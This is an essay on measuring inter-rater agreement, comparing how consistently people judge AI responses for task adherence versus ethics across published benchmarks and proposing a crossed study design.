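Many papers describe coefficients in words using a scale that J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. Values from 0 to 0.20 are "slight" agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary but thought them a useful guide.

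Labels such as "substantial" and "fair" can mislead even when an author uses only kappa. The raters with 90% accuracy have "substantial" agreement when half of the items are unacceptable and "fair" agreement when a tenth are. A reader who saw "substantial" for adherence and "fair" for ethics would probably conclude that the raters found ethics harder, even if their accuracy was the same for both.

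Landis and Koch's scale is even less suitable for AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable, so researchers should not apply the scale's words to AC1, but some still do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether 908 comments in reviews of scientific papers were correct, and they agreed 85.8% of the time. The results table labels their kappa of 0.28 "fair" and their AC1 of 0.82 "almost perfect", although both were calculated from the same judgments.

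That table at least gives both values, whereas *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a test of how well models locate events in videos, reports AC1 without kappa. It describes agreement on its quality checks as "substantial to near-perfect". The lowest AC1, for videos of surgery, is 0.782, with raw agreement of 83%. If the two annotators used the labels at similar rates, these figures imply a kappa of only about 0.1 to 0.3. The raters who didn't read the responses would also have had "substantial" agreement, with an AC1 of 0.78.

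### Intervals

An agreement coefficient is an estimate from a sample of items, and it can be very imprecise. In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland*, each pair of annotators shared 40 articles, and one pair had a kappa of 0.47, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.73. In *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, Cicchetti and Fleiss found by simulation that the standard significance test for weighted kappa needs at least 20 to 100 cases to work properly, depending on the number of levels. A precise estimate may need many more.

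A common way to calculate an interval is the bootstrap. The researcher draws items at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as large as the original. Each item keeps all of its labels. The researcher then recalculates the coefficient, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Related items should be drawn together. Piccioli and colleagues drew whole court judgments because one judgment could contain several legal issues. Similarly, a researcher who collected several AI responses to each request should draw requests rather than individual responses. Drawing only items treats the raters as fixed, so the interval reflects how much the result might change with other items but not with other raters. A researcher who wants to generalise to other raters should also draw raters at random.

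Skewed labels make intervals wider. With 100 items, the standard formula gives an interval of about 0.68 to 0.92 for the balanced table (kappa 0.80) and about 0.16 to 0.73 for the skewed table (kappa 0.44). The bootstrap can also give odd results when labels are very skewed. The upper limit of 1.000 in Young and Moody's interval probably comes from bootstrap samples that contained no disagreement, which their calculation seems to have scored as perfect agreement.

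A comparison of adherence and ethics needs an interval for the difference between the two coefficients. If the two sets are independent, the interval for the difference of 0.36 runs from about 0.04 to 0.67. This excludes zero even though the separate intervals for 0.80 and 0.44 overlap slightly, so overlap alone is not enough to attribute the difference to chance. If raters answered both questions about the same items, the researcher should draw each item with its adherence and ethics labels together, then calculate both coefficients and their difference in every sample.

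Even an interval that excludes zero does not show why the coefficients differ. The two tables have the same raw agreement, so this difference comes entirely from their label frequencies.

### What to report

Researchers should choose their statistics before they see the labels, since a later choice could favour either question. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) is a good example. Two annotators labelled 120 records of AI agents at work, and the plan specified both kappa and AC1 in advance. For one question, the paper reports final results of 74.2% raw agreement, a kappa of 0.306 and an AC1 of 0.595.

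For each question, the published record should include:

- The full table of label pairs. Readers can calculate any of these coefficients from it for two raters. With more raters, the researcher should publish each rater's label for every item.
- How often each rater used each label. This shows whether the labels were skewed and whether one rater was stricter than another.
- Raw agreement, both overall and for each label. In the 85, 5, 5, 5 table, agreement is 94% on "acceptable" and 50% on "unacceptable", which the overall figure of 90% hides.
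- Two coefficients that respond differently to skewed labels, such as kappa and AC1. If adherence is ahead on one and ethics on the other, the result depends on the choice of coefficient. If the same question is ahead on both, a difference in prevalence is a less likely explanation. It remains possible, because both coefficients can fall when raters are less accurate about the more common label.
- The number of items, an interval for each coefficient, and an interval for the difference between adherence and ethics, with a note of whether the researcher resampled items, requests or raters.

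## From an unmatched comparison to a matched one

Two figures from 2026 make the gap in agreement between task adherence and ethics look very large. In *TRACE BENCH* (2026), which tests how well language models play assigned characters, seven people judged whether models had met the requirements of their roles, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.73. In *GAIN*, Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami (2026) asked people what they would do when a company's rule conflicts with its goals, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.11. Someone could cite these figures together as evidence that people agree about instructions but not about values.

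### Auditing the pair

One of the characters in *TRACE BENCH* is Mateo Vilar, a senior accounting director at the port of Barcelona. A distant cousin wants him to release a shipment now and deal with the tax later. The researchers turned his profile into a checklist of 33 requirements, such as giving his correct name and title and refusing to release goods before they clear customs. A second language model plays the cousin and steers the conversation so that each requirement comes up. To check the scoring, the researchers drew 600 requirements at random from conversations with 26 models. Each annotator read the profile, the whole conversation and one requirement, then marked the requirement as completed or failed.

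In one *GAIN* scenario, a software company has a rule against building custom features because it wants to treat all customers fairly, but a large client threatens to cancel unless it gets one. Some versions add pressure to break the rule, such as a bonus for the employee or a private assurance from an executive. Participants chose whether to comply with the rule, deviate from it or escalate the decision to a superior.

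| | *TRACE BENCH* | *GAIN* |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the model meet this requirement of its role? | What would you do in this situation? |
| Standard | A written requirement | Own judgment, with the company's rule as one consideration |
| Items | 600 requirements, drawn at random | 1,200 scenarios, chosen to be dilemmas |
| Form | One requirement at a time, two answers | One overall decision, three answers |
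| Raters | The same seven people throughout, apparently lab staff | Seven crowdworkers per scenario, all with work experience |
| Statistic | Fleiss's kappa, 0.73 | Krippendorff's alpha, 0.11 |

Unlike the other differences, the choice of statistic hardly matters. When the labels are unordered and none are missing, alpha exceeds Fleiss's kappa by (1 − kappa) / *n*, where *n* is the total number of labels. Kawarada and colleagues collected 8,400 labels, so the two would differ by about 0.0001. The chance correction doesn't create the gap either, because the gap also appears in estimates of raw agreement. The 26 models met 85% of their requirements on average, and if the annotators marked a similar share as completed, a kappa of 0.73 implies raw agreement of about 93%. The published shares of each choice in *GAIN* imply raw agreement of roughly 45%.

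All the other differences could contribute to the gap. Kawarada and colleagues rejected or revised any scenario that lacked a sufficient dilemma, and they treat the low alpha as evidence that their selection worked. The *TRACE BENCH* researchers instead checked and repaired their requirements so that each was clear enough to test. Their paper credits seven people with the human evaluation, and four of them also helped build the test. If these were the seven annotators, they knew how the lab understood its requirements, while the crowdworkers had only the scenario.

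The questions also don't measure ethics or task adherence well. Two crowdworkers could both think that complying and escalating are acceptable, but if one would comply and the other would escalate, their answers count as a disagreement. Many of the conflicts are as much commercial as moral. The *TRACE BENCH* question is closer to task adherence, but the researchers acknowledge that a checklist is a poor measure of charm, emotional nuance and immersion. Someone who asks a model to play Mateo probably wants those qualities too, and raters might disagree about them.

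### Replacing one study at a time

The gap between the two figures also depends heavily on the choice of studies. In *DelegationBench* (2026), three annotators read 156 scenarios and chose whether an AI agent should "act", "ask", "request" or "refuse". Their alpha was 0.44, four times the *GAIN* figure, even though they had one more answer to choose from. Merging "ask", "request" and "refuse" into one category raised alpha to 0.54.

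Using the ethics figure from *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) would reverse the gap. Seventeen participants rated how harmful models' responses were on a five-point scale, and their alpha was 0.80, slightly above the *TRACE BENCH* figure for adherence. Alpha ranged from 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5's responses to 0.82 for GPT-4o's, so the choice of model could put agreement on ethics above or below agreement on adherence. Using a different adherence figure could also narrow the gap, because the drug-discovery experts who rated scope adherence had a kappa of at most 0.27, not far above the 0.11 in *GAIN*.

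Even with the *GAIN* scenarios, raters agree on some questions. Kawarada and colleagues had three other crowdworkers rate all 1,200 scenarios from 1 to 5, and alpha was 0.78 for plausibility, 0.70 for clarity and 0.64 for how hard a dilemma the scenario posed. These alphas count close scores as partial agreement, so they are not strictly comparable with 0.11. But they suggest that people can agree that a decision is hard while disagreeing about what to do.

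The original comparison therefore shows only that people checking written requirements for a fictional character agreed with each other much more than people choosing what to do in selected business dilemmas. We can't estimate from it how much of that difference comes from the subject, task adherence or ethics, rather than from the design of the tasks.

### Refusal and harm in the same responses

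In a better comparison, the same people answer both questions about the same responses. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) came close to this with its test set, WildGuardTest. Three annotators judged whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response refused it and whether the response was harmful for each of 1,725 prompt-response pairs. Fleiss's kappa was 0.55 for prompt harm, 0.72 for refusal and 0.50 for response harm.

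The raters, responses and statistic are the same for refusal and response harm, so they cannot explain the gap of 0.22. The label frequencies can explain much of it. The majority labels classify about 34% of responses as refusals but only 17% as harmful. If individual annotators used the labels at similar rates, the kappas imply these values:

| Question | Share answering yes | Fleiss's kappa | Implied raw agreement | Implied AC1 |
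|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the response refuse? | 34% | 0.72 | 88% | 0.77 |
| Was the response harmful? | 17% | 0.50 | 86% | 0.80 |
| Was the prompt harmful? | 46% | 0.55 | 78% | 0.56 |

Raw agreement differs by only about 2 percentage points between refusal and response harm, and AC1 is slightly higher for harm. If annotators err independently and at the same rate whichever of a task's two labels is correct, as in the earlier example of equally accurate raters, they would be right about 93% of the time on refusal and 92% on response harm.

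These estimates are rough because majority labels can leave out minority votes for "harmful", annotators could answer "unsure", and the published label counts add up to slightly more than 1,725 for each question. If individual annotators called 22% of responses harmful instead of 17%, raw agreement on harm would be 83% and AC1 would be 0.74. Agreement on refusal would then be higher on every measure, but the gap on the other measures would be smaller than the gap in kappa.

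The written criteria were also more complete for refusal than for harm. For refusal, Rao and colleagues described three kinds of response that count as refusals and six that do not, including responses that refuse and then answer anyway. For harm, they listed broad categories such as misinformation and malicious uses, then asked annotators to use their best judgment about anything else that seemed harmful by common sense.

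Even when both questions are asked about the same responses, one question may have a larger share of borderline items. The researchers generated many of the responses by instructing language models either to refuse or to comply, which probably left few cases in between. They did not instruct the models to make each response clearly harmful or clearly harmless. A researcher could sort the responses into strata for each question and reweight them, but a new set with more partial refusals would be a better test.

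Refusal is also only a small part of task adherence. Rao and colleagues gave annotators an example in which a model responds to a bomb-making request by explaining how to make a bath bomb. They count this as compliance because the model shows no sign of refusing, but the response plainly fails to do what the user asked. Similarly, a 400-word answer to a request for 100 words fails to follow the instructions but is not a refusal. Annotators who agree about refusal could therefore still disagree about adherence.

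Similar kappas can be as hard to interpret as different ones. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), researchers collected new labels for prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong in the wider WildGuard collection, choosing them as borderline cases. Kappa was still 0.55, the same as for prompt harm in WildGuardTest. This could mean that prompts that are hard for a classifier are no harder for people. But the new annotators used a four-point scale, which the researchers merged into two levels before calculating kappa, so the different scale could have offset the effect of harder prompts.

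### Helpfulness and harmlessness in BeaverTails

In *BEAVERTAILS*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness on a much larger scale. Annotators labelled more than 330,000 question-and-answer pairs as safe or unsafe. They also ranked responses to the same prompt, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness, which produced about 362,000 comparisons of each kind.

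| Judgment | Raw agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which response is more helpful? | 62.4% | 0.25 |
| Which response is more harmless? | 60.9% | 0.22 |
| Is this response safe or unsafe? | 81.7% | 0.63 |

(The kappas assume that chance agreement is 50% for the rankings, and use the published share of safe labels for the third row.)

Agreement was only 1.5 percentage points higher for helpfulness than for harmlessness when both judgments were rankings. Agreement was almost 21 points higher for a safety label than for a harmlessness ranking. The form of the judgment therefore seems to have affected agreement far more than the subject did. Comparing the helpfulness ranking with the safety label would make it look as if people agree much more about ethics than about helpfulness.

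*Safe RLHF* (2023), a sister project, found a similarly small difference. Its crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. When they gave a single preference combining the two, they agreed 61.7% of the time.

*BEAVERTAILS* required annotators to rank every safe response above every unsafe one, using safety labels from an earlier stage. Annotators who saw the same labels therefore had to agree whenever one response was safe and the other was not. If a fifth of the comparisons were between a safe and an unsafe response, agreement on the rest would be (0.609 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 51%, hardly better than chance. If annotators saw different labels, the rule would have carried disagreement from the earlier stage into the ranking. The paper does not give the share of comparisons between safe and unsafe responses, so the rule's effect on the 60.9% agreement is unclear.

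The prompts were also unusual, since most came from a collection that people had written to provoke harmful answers. The researchers told annotators to ignore law and morality when they ranked helpfulness, so a more detailed plan for a crime counted as more helpful. Some annotators may have found this hard to do, which would lower agreement on helpfulness. The same people might have agreed more on everyday requests.

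A safety label and a ranking differ in difficulty as well as in format. One small model wrote all the responses to a prompt, and two of them could be equally unsafe. Annotators could easily agree that both were unsafe and still disagree about which was worse. The study has no "helpful" or "unhelpful" label, so it can't show whether one would have raised agreement on helpfulness by as much.

### How the BeaverTails annotators learned to agree

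The 81.7% agreement on safety labels also reflects extensive training. A data-labelling company tested about 200 candidates and selected the 70 who matched at least 90% of the researchers' answers. Even so, Ji and colleagues rejected every batch in the first two weeks. Annotators and researchers disagreed about whether an incorrect answer could be harmless, and about how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control and marijuana legalisation.

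At first, annotators judged safety and ranked the responses in a single step. The researchers then split the work into two stages and replaced the general safety question with 14 yes-or-no questions about kinds of harm. A response counted as safe only if it passed all 14. After this change, agreement between annotators and researchers rose by about 15% in quality checks. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%, while the company trained its workers and discussed their questions with the researchers almost daily.

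These percentages measure how often annotators agreed with the researchers, not with one another, but the training probably raised agreement among annotators too. It also gave annotators set answers to some contested moral questions. For example, the guidelines classify a strong opinion on a controversial political subject as unsafe and a balanced answer as safe.

Because the researchers changed the questions, the stages and the training together, nobody can tell how much each contributed. A fair comparison would put the same effort into helpfulness.

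### Refusal and unsafe help in a 2026 study

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, provide a newer comparison of refusal with harm. They tested whether models respond less safely when a risky request contains more concrete detail. Each model first described what the user wanted and then, separately, responded to the request. Three language models labelled the results, and the researchers calculated Cohen's kappa for each pair of them:

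| Field | Possible labels | Kappa between pairs of models |
|---|---|---|
| Did the response refuse? | 2 | 0.74 to 0.82 |
| Did it help with the risky aim? | 2 | 0.49 to 0.61 |
| How safe was it overall? | 5 | 0.16 to 0.50 |
| Did the model understand the request? | 2 | 0.25 to 0.48 |
| How fully did it understand the request? | 5 | 0.08 to 0.25 |

The gap between refusal and unsafe help ranged from 0.13 to 0.33 across pairs of models. Every pair also agreed more about unsafe help, which had two labels, than about overall safety, which had five, so the form of a question and its subject both seem to affect agreement. The lowest kappas were for how fully a model had understood the request, which requires a judgment about someone's intention but does not measure task adherence.

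(Kappa was also 1.00 for whether a model had wrongly refused a harmless request, but the final labels contain only one such refusal in 2,000 responses.)

People might not show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues had two people label 400 records, including extra borderline cases, and a third person settle their disagreements. The study's final labels matched this human consensus with a kappa of 0.57 for refusal and 0.53 for unsafe help, a gap of only 0.04. Kappa was 0.74 for whether the model had understood the request. The paper gives no kappa between the two human annotators, so these figures don't show how well people agree with each other.

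### Studies where ethics comes out ahead

Some studies that ask about helpfulness find the opposite gap. In *Athena* (2024), three people judged the same records of AI agents at work. Their average kappa was 0.76 for safety but 0.44 for helpfulness. *Athena* attributes the difference to the annotators having no shared definition of helpfulness. If that is right, the gap comes partly from the standard they were applying.

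*AgentBoundary* (2026) reports an even wider gap. Annotators scored agents from 0 to 3, and their scores matched 49.6% of the time on helpfulness and 91.5% on how risky the agent's use of tools was. Skewed labels probably explain some of this gap. Counting adjacent scores as agreement raised agreement on helpfulness to 68.2%, but on risk only to 91.7%. Raters therefore seldom differed by exactly one point on risk, as would happen if most agents got the same score at one end of the scale. Calculating kappa would require the label frequencies.

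| Study | Adherence side | Ethics side | Which is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Refusal: kappa 0.72 | Harmful response: kappa 0.50 | Adherence |
| Wang and colleagues (models as raters) | Refusal: kappa 0.74 to 0.82 | Unsafe help: kappa 0.49 to 0.61 | Adherence |
| Ji and colleagues | Helpfulness ranking: 62.4% | Harmlessness ranking: 60.9% | Nearly equal |
| *Safe RLHF* | Helpfulness: 69.0% | Safety: 66.5% | Nearly equal |
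| *Athena* | Helpfulness: kappa 0.44 | Safety: kappa 0.76 | Ethics |
| *AgentBoundary* | Helpfulness score: 49.6% | Risk score: 91.5% | Ethics |

Raters agree clearly more on adherence than on ethics only in the studies that use refusal as the measure of adherence. Raters can often recognise a refusal from a sentence or two. No study that measures adherence by helpfulness finds clearly higher agreement on it than on ethics, and helpfulness covers quality and relevance as well as whether the response did what the user asked. The choice of question could explain why some studies find a gap and others don't, though six studies are too few to establish a rule. None of the six had raters judge directly whether the response followed the instruction.

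### A crossed design

Each earlier study varied only some parts of the task. Röttger and colleagues varied the standard for hate speech, Qin and colleagues varied the form of judgments about instructions, and Rao and colleagues varied the subject. *BEAVERTAILS* varied subject and form, but left out the label for helpfulness. A crossed design uses every combination of subject, standard and form, so it can show whether a change such as adding written criteria affects agreement on adherence and ethics equally.

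A study could randomly assign raters to four groups:

| | One overall verdict | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Supplied standard | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Every group judges both adherence and ethics in counterbalanced sessions, and raters stay in the same group throughout.

The two checklists need different wording. For the tobacco business plan, raters in Group 2 might answer "Do you personally feel that the plan is honest enough about health risks?" Raters in Group 4 might answer "Does the plan mention the main health risks that the attached criteria list?" Both questions are about health risks, but only the second comes with a definition of what counts. Raters in Group 3 read the full criteria and give a single verdict. The researcher combines the answers on each checklist into one verdict by a rule set in advance, so all four groups produce a yes or no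 for each response.

The responses should cover all four combinations of adherence and acceptability. With 300 responses, people who will not be raters could choose 75 that seem to succeed on both questions, 75 that seem to fail on both, 75 that seem to fail only on adherence, and 75 that seem to fail only on acceptability. About half of the responses then fail on each question, so the agreement expected by chance is close to 50% for both. This avoids the problem in WildGuardTest, where refusals were twice as common as harmful responses. It also prevents raters from answering one question by relying on the other. The set should include equal numbers of borderline cases for each question.

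If each group has 24 raters and six of them judge each response, every rater judges 75 responses on both questions. The study collects 14,400 verdicts, counting each completed checklist as one verdict and excluding any repeats.

### The contrast to estimate

In each group, the gap is agreement on adherence minus agreement on ethics. Suppose that the study produces these results:

| Group | Adherence | Ethics | Gap |
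|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Own judgment, overall verdict | 76% | 66% | 10 points |
| 2. Own judgment, checklist | 80% | 71% | 9 points |
| 3. Supplied standard, overall verdict | 86% | 80% | 6 points |
| 4. Supplied standard, checklist | 90% | 86% | 4 points |

The usual unmatched comparison takes adherence from Group 4 and ethics from Group 1, which gives 90 − 66 = 24 points. Giving the ethics raters a standard raises their agreement from 66% to 80%, and giving them a checklist as well raises it to 86%. Of the 24 points, the standard therefore accounts for 14, the checklist for 6, and the remaining 4 are the gap between matched tasks. (If the checklist came before the standard, they would account for 5 and 15 points instead, so a researcher should report both orders.)

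The main contrast could be the average gap in Groups 3 and 4, because supplying a standard is the most direct test of the claim about specification. In this example, that gap is 5 points. A second contrast compares it with the average gap in Groups 1 and 2, which is 9.5 points. The 4.5-point difference estimates how much supplying a standard narrows the gap.

### Separating responses from raters

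Agreement percentages don't show why raters disagree. A mixed-effects model can help, because it estimates how much verdicts vary between responses and how much they vary between raters. For each question in each group, a simple version is:

log-odds that rater *j* passes response *i* = *m* + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of a pass divided by the chance of a fail. The term *m* sets the overall pass rate, *u*ᵢ is higher for responses that raters pass more readily, and *v*ⱼ is higher for more lenient raters. The model assumes that *u* and *v* each follow a bell curve, and estimates their variances. A measure of consistency is then:

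consistency = variance of *u* / (variance of *u* + variance of *v* + 3.29)

The 3.29 is π²/3, the variance that this kind of model assigns to what its other terms don't explain. Consistency is near 1 when verdicts depend almost entirely on the response, and near 0 when they depend mostly on the rater or on chance. The formula doesn't include the overall pass rate, so skewed labels affect this measure less than they affect kappa, provided the bell curves are a reasonable approximation.

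| Hypothetical result | Variance of *u* | Variance of *v* | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | 9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Ethics, if some raters are much stricter | 9 | 5 | 0.52 |
| Ethics, if raters object to different responses | 4 | 0.5 | 0.51 |

The two ethics results are almost equally far below adherence but have different causes. A clearer threshold might bring raters together if some are stricter than others, but it would do little if they are equally strict and object to different responses. The last row could also arise if raters were careless about ethics, or if the responses differed less in acceptability than in adherence. Repeated ratings would help detect carelessness, and careful selection of responses would make the second explanation less likely.

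The design Wang and colleagues used to study AI behavior is a partial model for this analysis of rater agreement. They wrote four versions of each risky request, with or without concrete detail and with or without an explicit warning sign. Comparing versions of the same request largely cancelled out differences between topics. A crossed study of raters can do the same by comparing adherence and ethics within each response.

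The study's results also show that researchers should choose the main analysis in advance, just like the agreement statistic. Explicit warning signs appeared to reduce refusals, and the reduction was highly significant in a mixed-effects model, but the interval estimated by resampling included zero.

### What would count for each side

The researcher also needs to decide in advance how large a gap must be to matter. Suppose the threshold is 5 percentage points, which is about 0.10 on kappa when the labels are balanced. With 300 responses and six raters per response, the 95% interval for the gap in one group would extend roughly 4 points either way. For the average of Groups 3 and 4, it might extend about 3 points. Both intervals would be wider if the researcher wanted to generalise to other raters.

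The results would then point in different directions:

- If the whole interval for the average gap in Groups 3 and 4 is above 5 points, the study supports the claim that people agree more about adherence. The support is stronger if the gap appears in both groups and does not depend on a few raters or responses.
- If the whole interval lies between −5 and 5 points, while the unmatched comparison still produces a large gap, the study supports the view that task design creates most of the usual difference. The large unmatched gap matters because it shows that these raters and responses can reproduce the effect that the study is trying to explain.
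- If the whole interval is below −5 points, people agree more about ethics once the tasks match, as they did without full matching in *Athena*.

The hypothetical average of 5 points would not settle the question, since its interval would run from about 2 to 8 points. A larger study would narrow the interval.

A smaller study could start with the 946 WildGuardTest prompts that most annotators labeled harmless. New raters could judge whether each response did what the user asked and whether it was acceptable. Harmful responses would probably be rare, so the researcher would need to add some. Both questions would have equally detailed criteria, and one group of raters could give overall verdicts while the other filled in checklists. This design would leave out the own-judgment groups, but it would ask about adherence directly instead of using refusal labels.

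## What a remaining gap would show

If raters in the crossed design still agree more about adherence than about ethics, the gap may come from a real difference in values, or from raters' mistakes and lack of information. If the gap disappears, task design may have caused it all along, or the researcher's matching may have removed what makes ethics hard.

### Matching too much

Epidemiologists call it over-matching when researchers make groups alike on something that is part of the effect they want to measure. For example, a study that compared smokers only with non-smokers whose lungs were equally damaged would miss much of the harm smoking does.

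A detailed ethics code can have the same result, because raters apply its rules without recording their objections. If the code accepts help with any lawful business, even raters who think nobody should help sell cigarettes will mark the tobacco plan as acceptable. Whoever writes the code then has to settle the ethical dispute instead of the raters.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell a story about UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by type of violence. The researchers focused on getting high agreement and achieved it, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as *Walker Texas Ranger*, an action crime show. Few viewers would group the two together. Kraus and Kroll argue that when a label depends on people's own beliefs and experiences, no written scheme can define it completely and still reflect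 how people judge. If they are right, a study that finds equal agreement on task adherence and ethics, using a detailed code for each, may have compared adherence with a substitute for ethics.

However, someone also has to decide what an instruction means, such as whether "short" means three sentences or a page, and the user might reject that decision. Adherence raters with detailed criteria are therefore also reporting what a code requires. The claim under test is also partly about whether people can check values. If raters can apply an ethics code as consistently as they apply an instruction, people can check values once someone has written them down. That would count against the claim even if many people disliked the code.

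It would not show that values are as easy to specify. To measure that, a researcher could have separate teams write the standards. Suppose two teams each write adherence criteria and an ethics code, and raters apply whatever they receive correctly 95% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two raters with the same standard then agree 90.5% of the time on either question. But suppose the teams' adherence criteria lead to different verdicts on 5% of responses, and their ethics codes on 25%. Raters with different standards will agree this often:

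- Adherence: 0.95 × 0.905 + 0.05 × 0.095 = about 86%
- Ethics: 0.75 × 0.905 + 0.25 × 0.095 = about 70%

(The 0.095 is the chance that exactly one of the two raters makes a mistake, which produces a match when the standards conflict.)

Agreement on the two questions is the same when raters share a standard but differs by 16 points when they don't. A researcher who supplies only one standard for each question would miss this gap. The teams writing the standards also need to be different enough, since two teams from the same company might write nearly the same ethics code.

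### Deciding what to hold fixed

Ambiguity and hard cases are arguably part of ethics, so removing them makes ethics look easier than it is. Words such as "harm" and "fair" have no sharp boundaries, and many moral questions are hard because two things people care about conflict. Removing unclear instructions also makes task adherence look easier than it is, because ordinary requests are vague too. For example, people ask for a "friendlier" email without having decided what would make it friendlier.

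Kraus and Kroll's distinction between noise and signal helps somewhat. Noise is unwanted variation that hides an item's true label, caused for example by a lapse in attention or a misunderstood guideline. Disagreement is signal when it comes from raters having to draw on their own beliefs and experiences. If two people count how often the name "Susan" appears in a document and get different totals, the difference is noise, but if they disagree about whether a remark is sexist, much of that disagreement may be signal.

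Adherence covers this whole range, not only the "Susan" end. Anyone can count the words in a response to "use exactly 100 words", but whether a response followed "make it sound warm" depends on the rater's own sense of warmth. Comparing word limits with moral dilemmas would therefore show more about the kinds of item than about adherence and ethics.

A researcher deciding which features to hold fixed can ask whether a difference between the tasks would remain if both sets of items came from ordinary use and the researcher prepared both tasks with equal care. If the difference would disappear, it comes from the study, and the researcher should remove it. If it would remain, it is a real difference between task adherence and ethics. The main comparison should then include it, and a second analysis can equalise it to find out how much of the gap it explains.

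| Difference between the tasks | Would it remain? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Two possible answers for adherence, five for ethics | No | Hold fixed |
| Trained raters for adherence, untrained for ethics | No | Hold fixed |
| More borderline items for ethics | Perhaps; a random sample of requests would show | Report the gap with the ordinary mix and with an equal mix |
| An instruction for adherence, no written code for ethics | Disputed | Run the study both ways |

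In the earlier hypothetical example, the gap was 2.3 points when 10% of the items in both sets were borderline. It would be about 5.5 points if 5% of real requests were borderline for adherence and 15% for ethics. The larger figure is the one a developer needs to estimate how often people will disagree in practice, while a researcher studying whether equally borderline cases divide people more when the question is moral needs the smaller one.

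*Beyond Consensus* groups the sources of disagreement into data, task and annotator factors. Researchers mostly choose the task factors, such as the wording of guidelines and the number of levels on a scale, so they should usually hold these fixed. Data factors, such as ambiguous text, may be inherent in the subject being studied. Annotator factors include carelessness, which researchers should try to reduce, and stable moral views, which are part of what an ethics study measures.

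The survey cites research in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Because raters' self-consistency limits how often they can agree with each other, raters like these would agree at most about 75% of the time, even if they all had the same values.

### Agreement and correctness

Raters can agree and all be wrong. Suppose the user who asked for a short summary wanted a full page, because their boss had complained that the last summary left too much out. If six raters all take "short" to mean three sentences, they will all mark the one-page response as a failure, agreeing perfectly but misunderstanding what the user wanted.

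Higher agreement can even go with lower accuracy. In a hypothetical example, raters in one group have learned a shared way of reading instructions that matches what users meant on 80% of items and leads to the wrong verdict on the rest. Each rater applies it correctly 95% of the time. Raters in the other group work separately. Each judges 85% of items correctly, and their mistakes are independent.

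| | Agreement with each other | Agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reading | 90.5% | 77% |
| Independent mistakes | 74.5% | 85% |

A researcher who measured only agreement between raters would prefer a group that agrees more but understands users less well. Training raters together could easily produce such a group.

A developer can resolve many disputes about task adherence by asking the user a single question, such as what they meant by "short". Herd's case for instruction-following relies partly on this kind of check. Ethical disputes can't be resolved this way, because nobody can settle whether it is right to help a tobacco company just by saying so. Agreement between outside raters does not measure this advantage, which would remain even if the gap between adherence and ethics were zero.

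But owners are often unsure. Someone who asks for a friendlier email may not know what they meant until they read two drafts, and may prefer a different one the next day. Suppose owners judge the same responses twice, a week apart, and give the same verdict 80% of the time. If the two verdicts are independent, such an owner gives the likelier answer about 89% of the time (0.89² + 0.11² is about 0.80). Even someone who always predicted that answer would therefore match the owner only about 89% of the time.

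Owners can also be wrong about whether they got what they wanted. A user who asks for a program that handles leap years knows what they asked for, but may not notice that the program fails in 2100. And if the owner is a company, its managers may disagree about what an instruction was for, so agreement between people is a problem again.

These difficulties reduce the advantage of having an owner but don't remove it. An unsure user can still decide, and that decision settles what the response has to do. To measure the advantage, a study could report how often raters match each other, how often they match the owner, and how often owners match their own earlier verdicts. If raters match owners almost as often as owners match themselves, asking the owners would add little.

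### Is moral disagreement fundamental?

People can also share moral mistakes. A panel of ancient Greek slaveholders might have agreed perfectly that slavery was permissible. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, uses the Greek view of slavery to show that disagreement alone does not rule out a correct answer, since the Greeks disagreed with us but may have been wrong. Low agreement among ethics raters would therefore not show that moral questions have no right answers.

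Philosophers have a more specific dispute about what disagreement shows. Moral realists believe that there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, and that people can discover them through careful inquiry. If so, one might expect moral views to converge over time, yet many disputes persist. Realists respond with what John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and their colleagues call "defusing explanations", which attribute disagreement to something other than a fundamental conflict of values. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, lists several:

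- People may apply the same principle in different circumstances. Two societies might both allow killing only in extreme circumstances, but differ about infanticide because their material conditions differ.
- They may have false or incomplete information, or disagree about a relevant question that is not itself moral.
- They may have something to gain from one answer.
- They may reason badly or overlook relevant considerations.
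- The case may have no definite answer, for instance because the concept of a person has no sharp boundary.

A disagreement is fundamental if it would remain after people had corrected all their errors of fact, reasoning and partiality. Nobody can observe people in that condition, so Doris and Plakias looked for actual disagreements that such errors don't seem to explain. Fitzpatrick reports that one of their examples comes from a study in which Chinese and American undergraduates read about a town where the authorities frame an innocent man for murder to prevent a deadly riot. The American students tended to call this wrong and the Chinese students tended to call it right, but the two groups did not differ significantly on factual questions, such as whether the innocent man would suffer.

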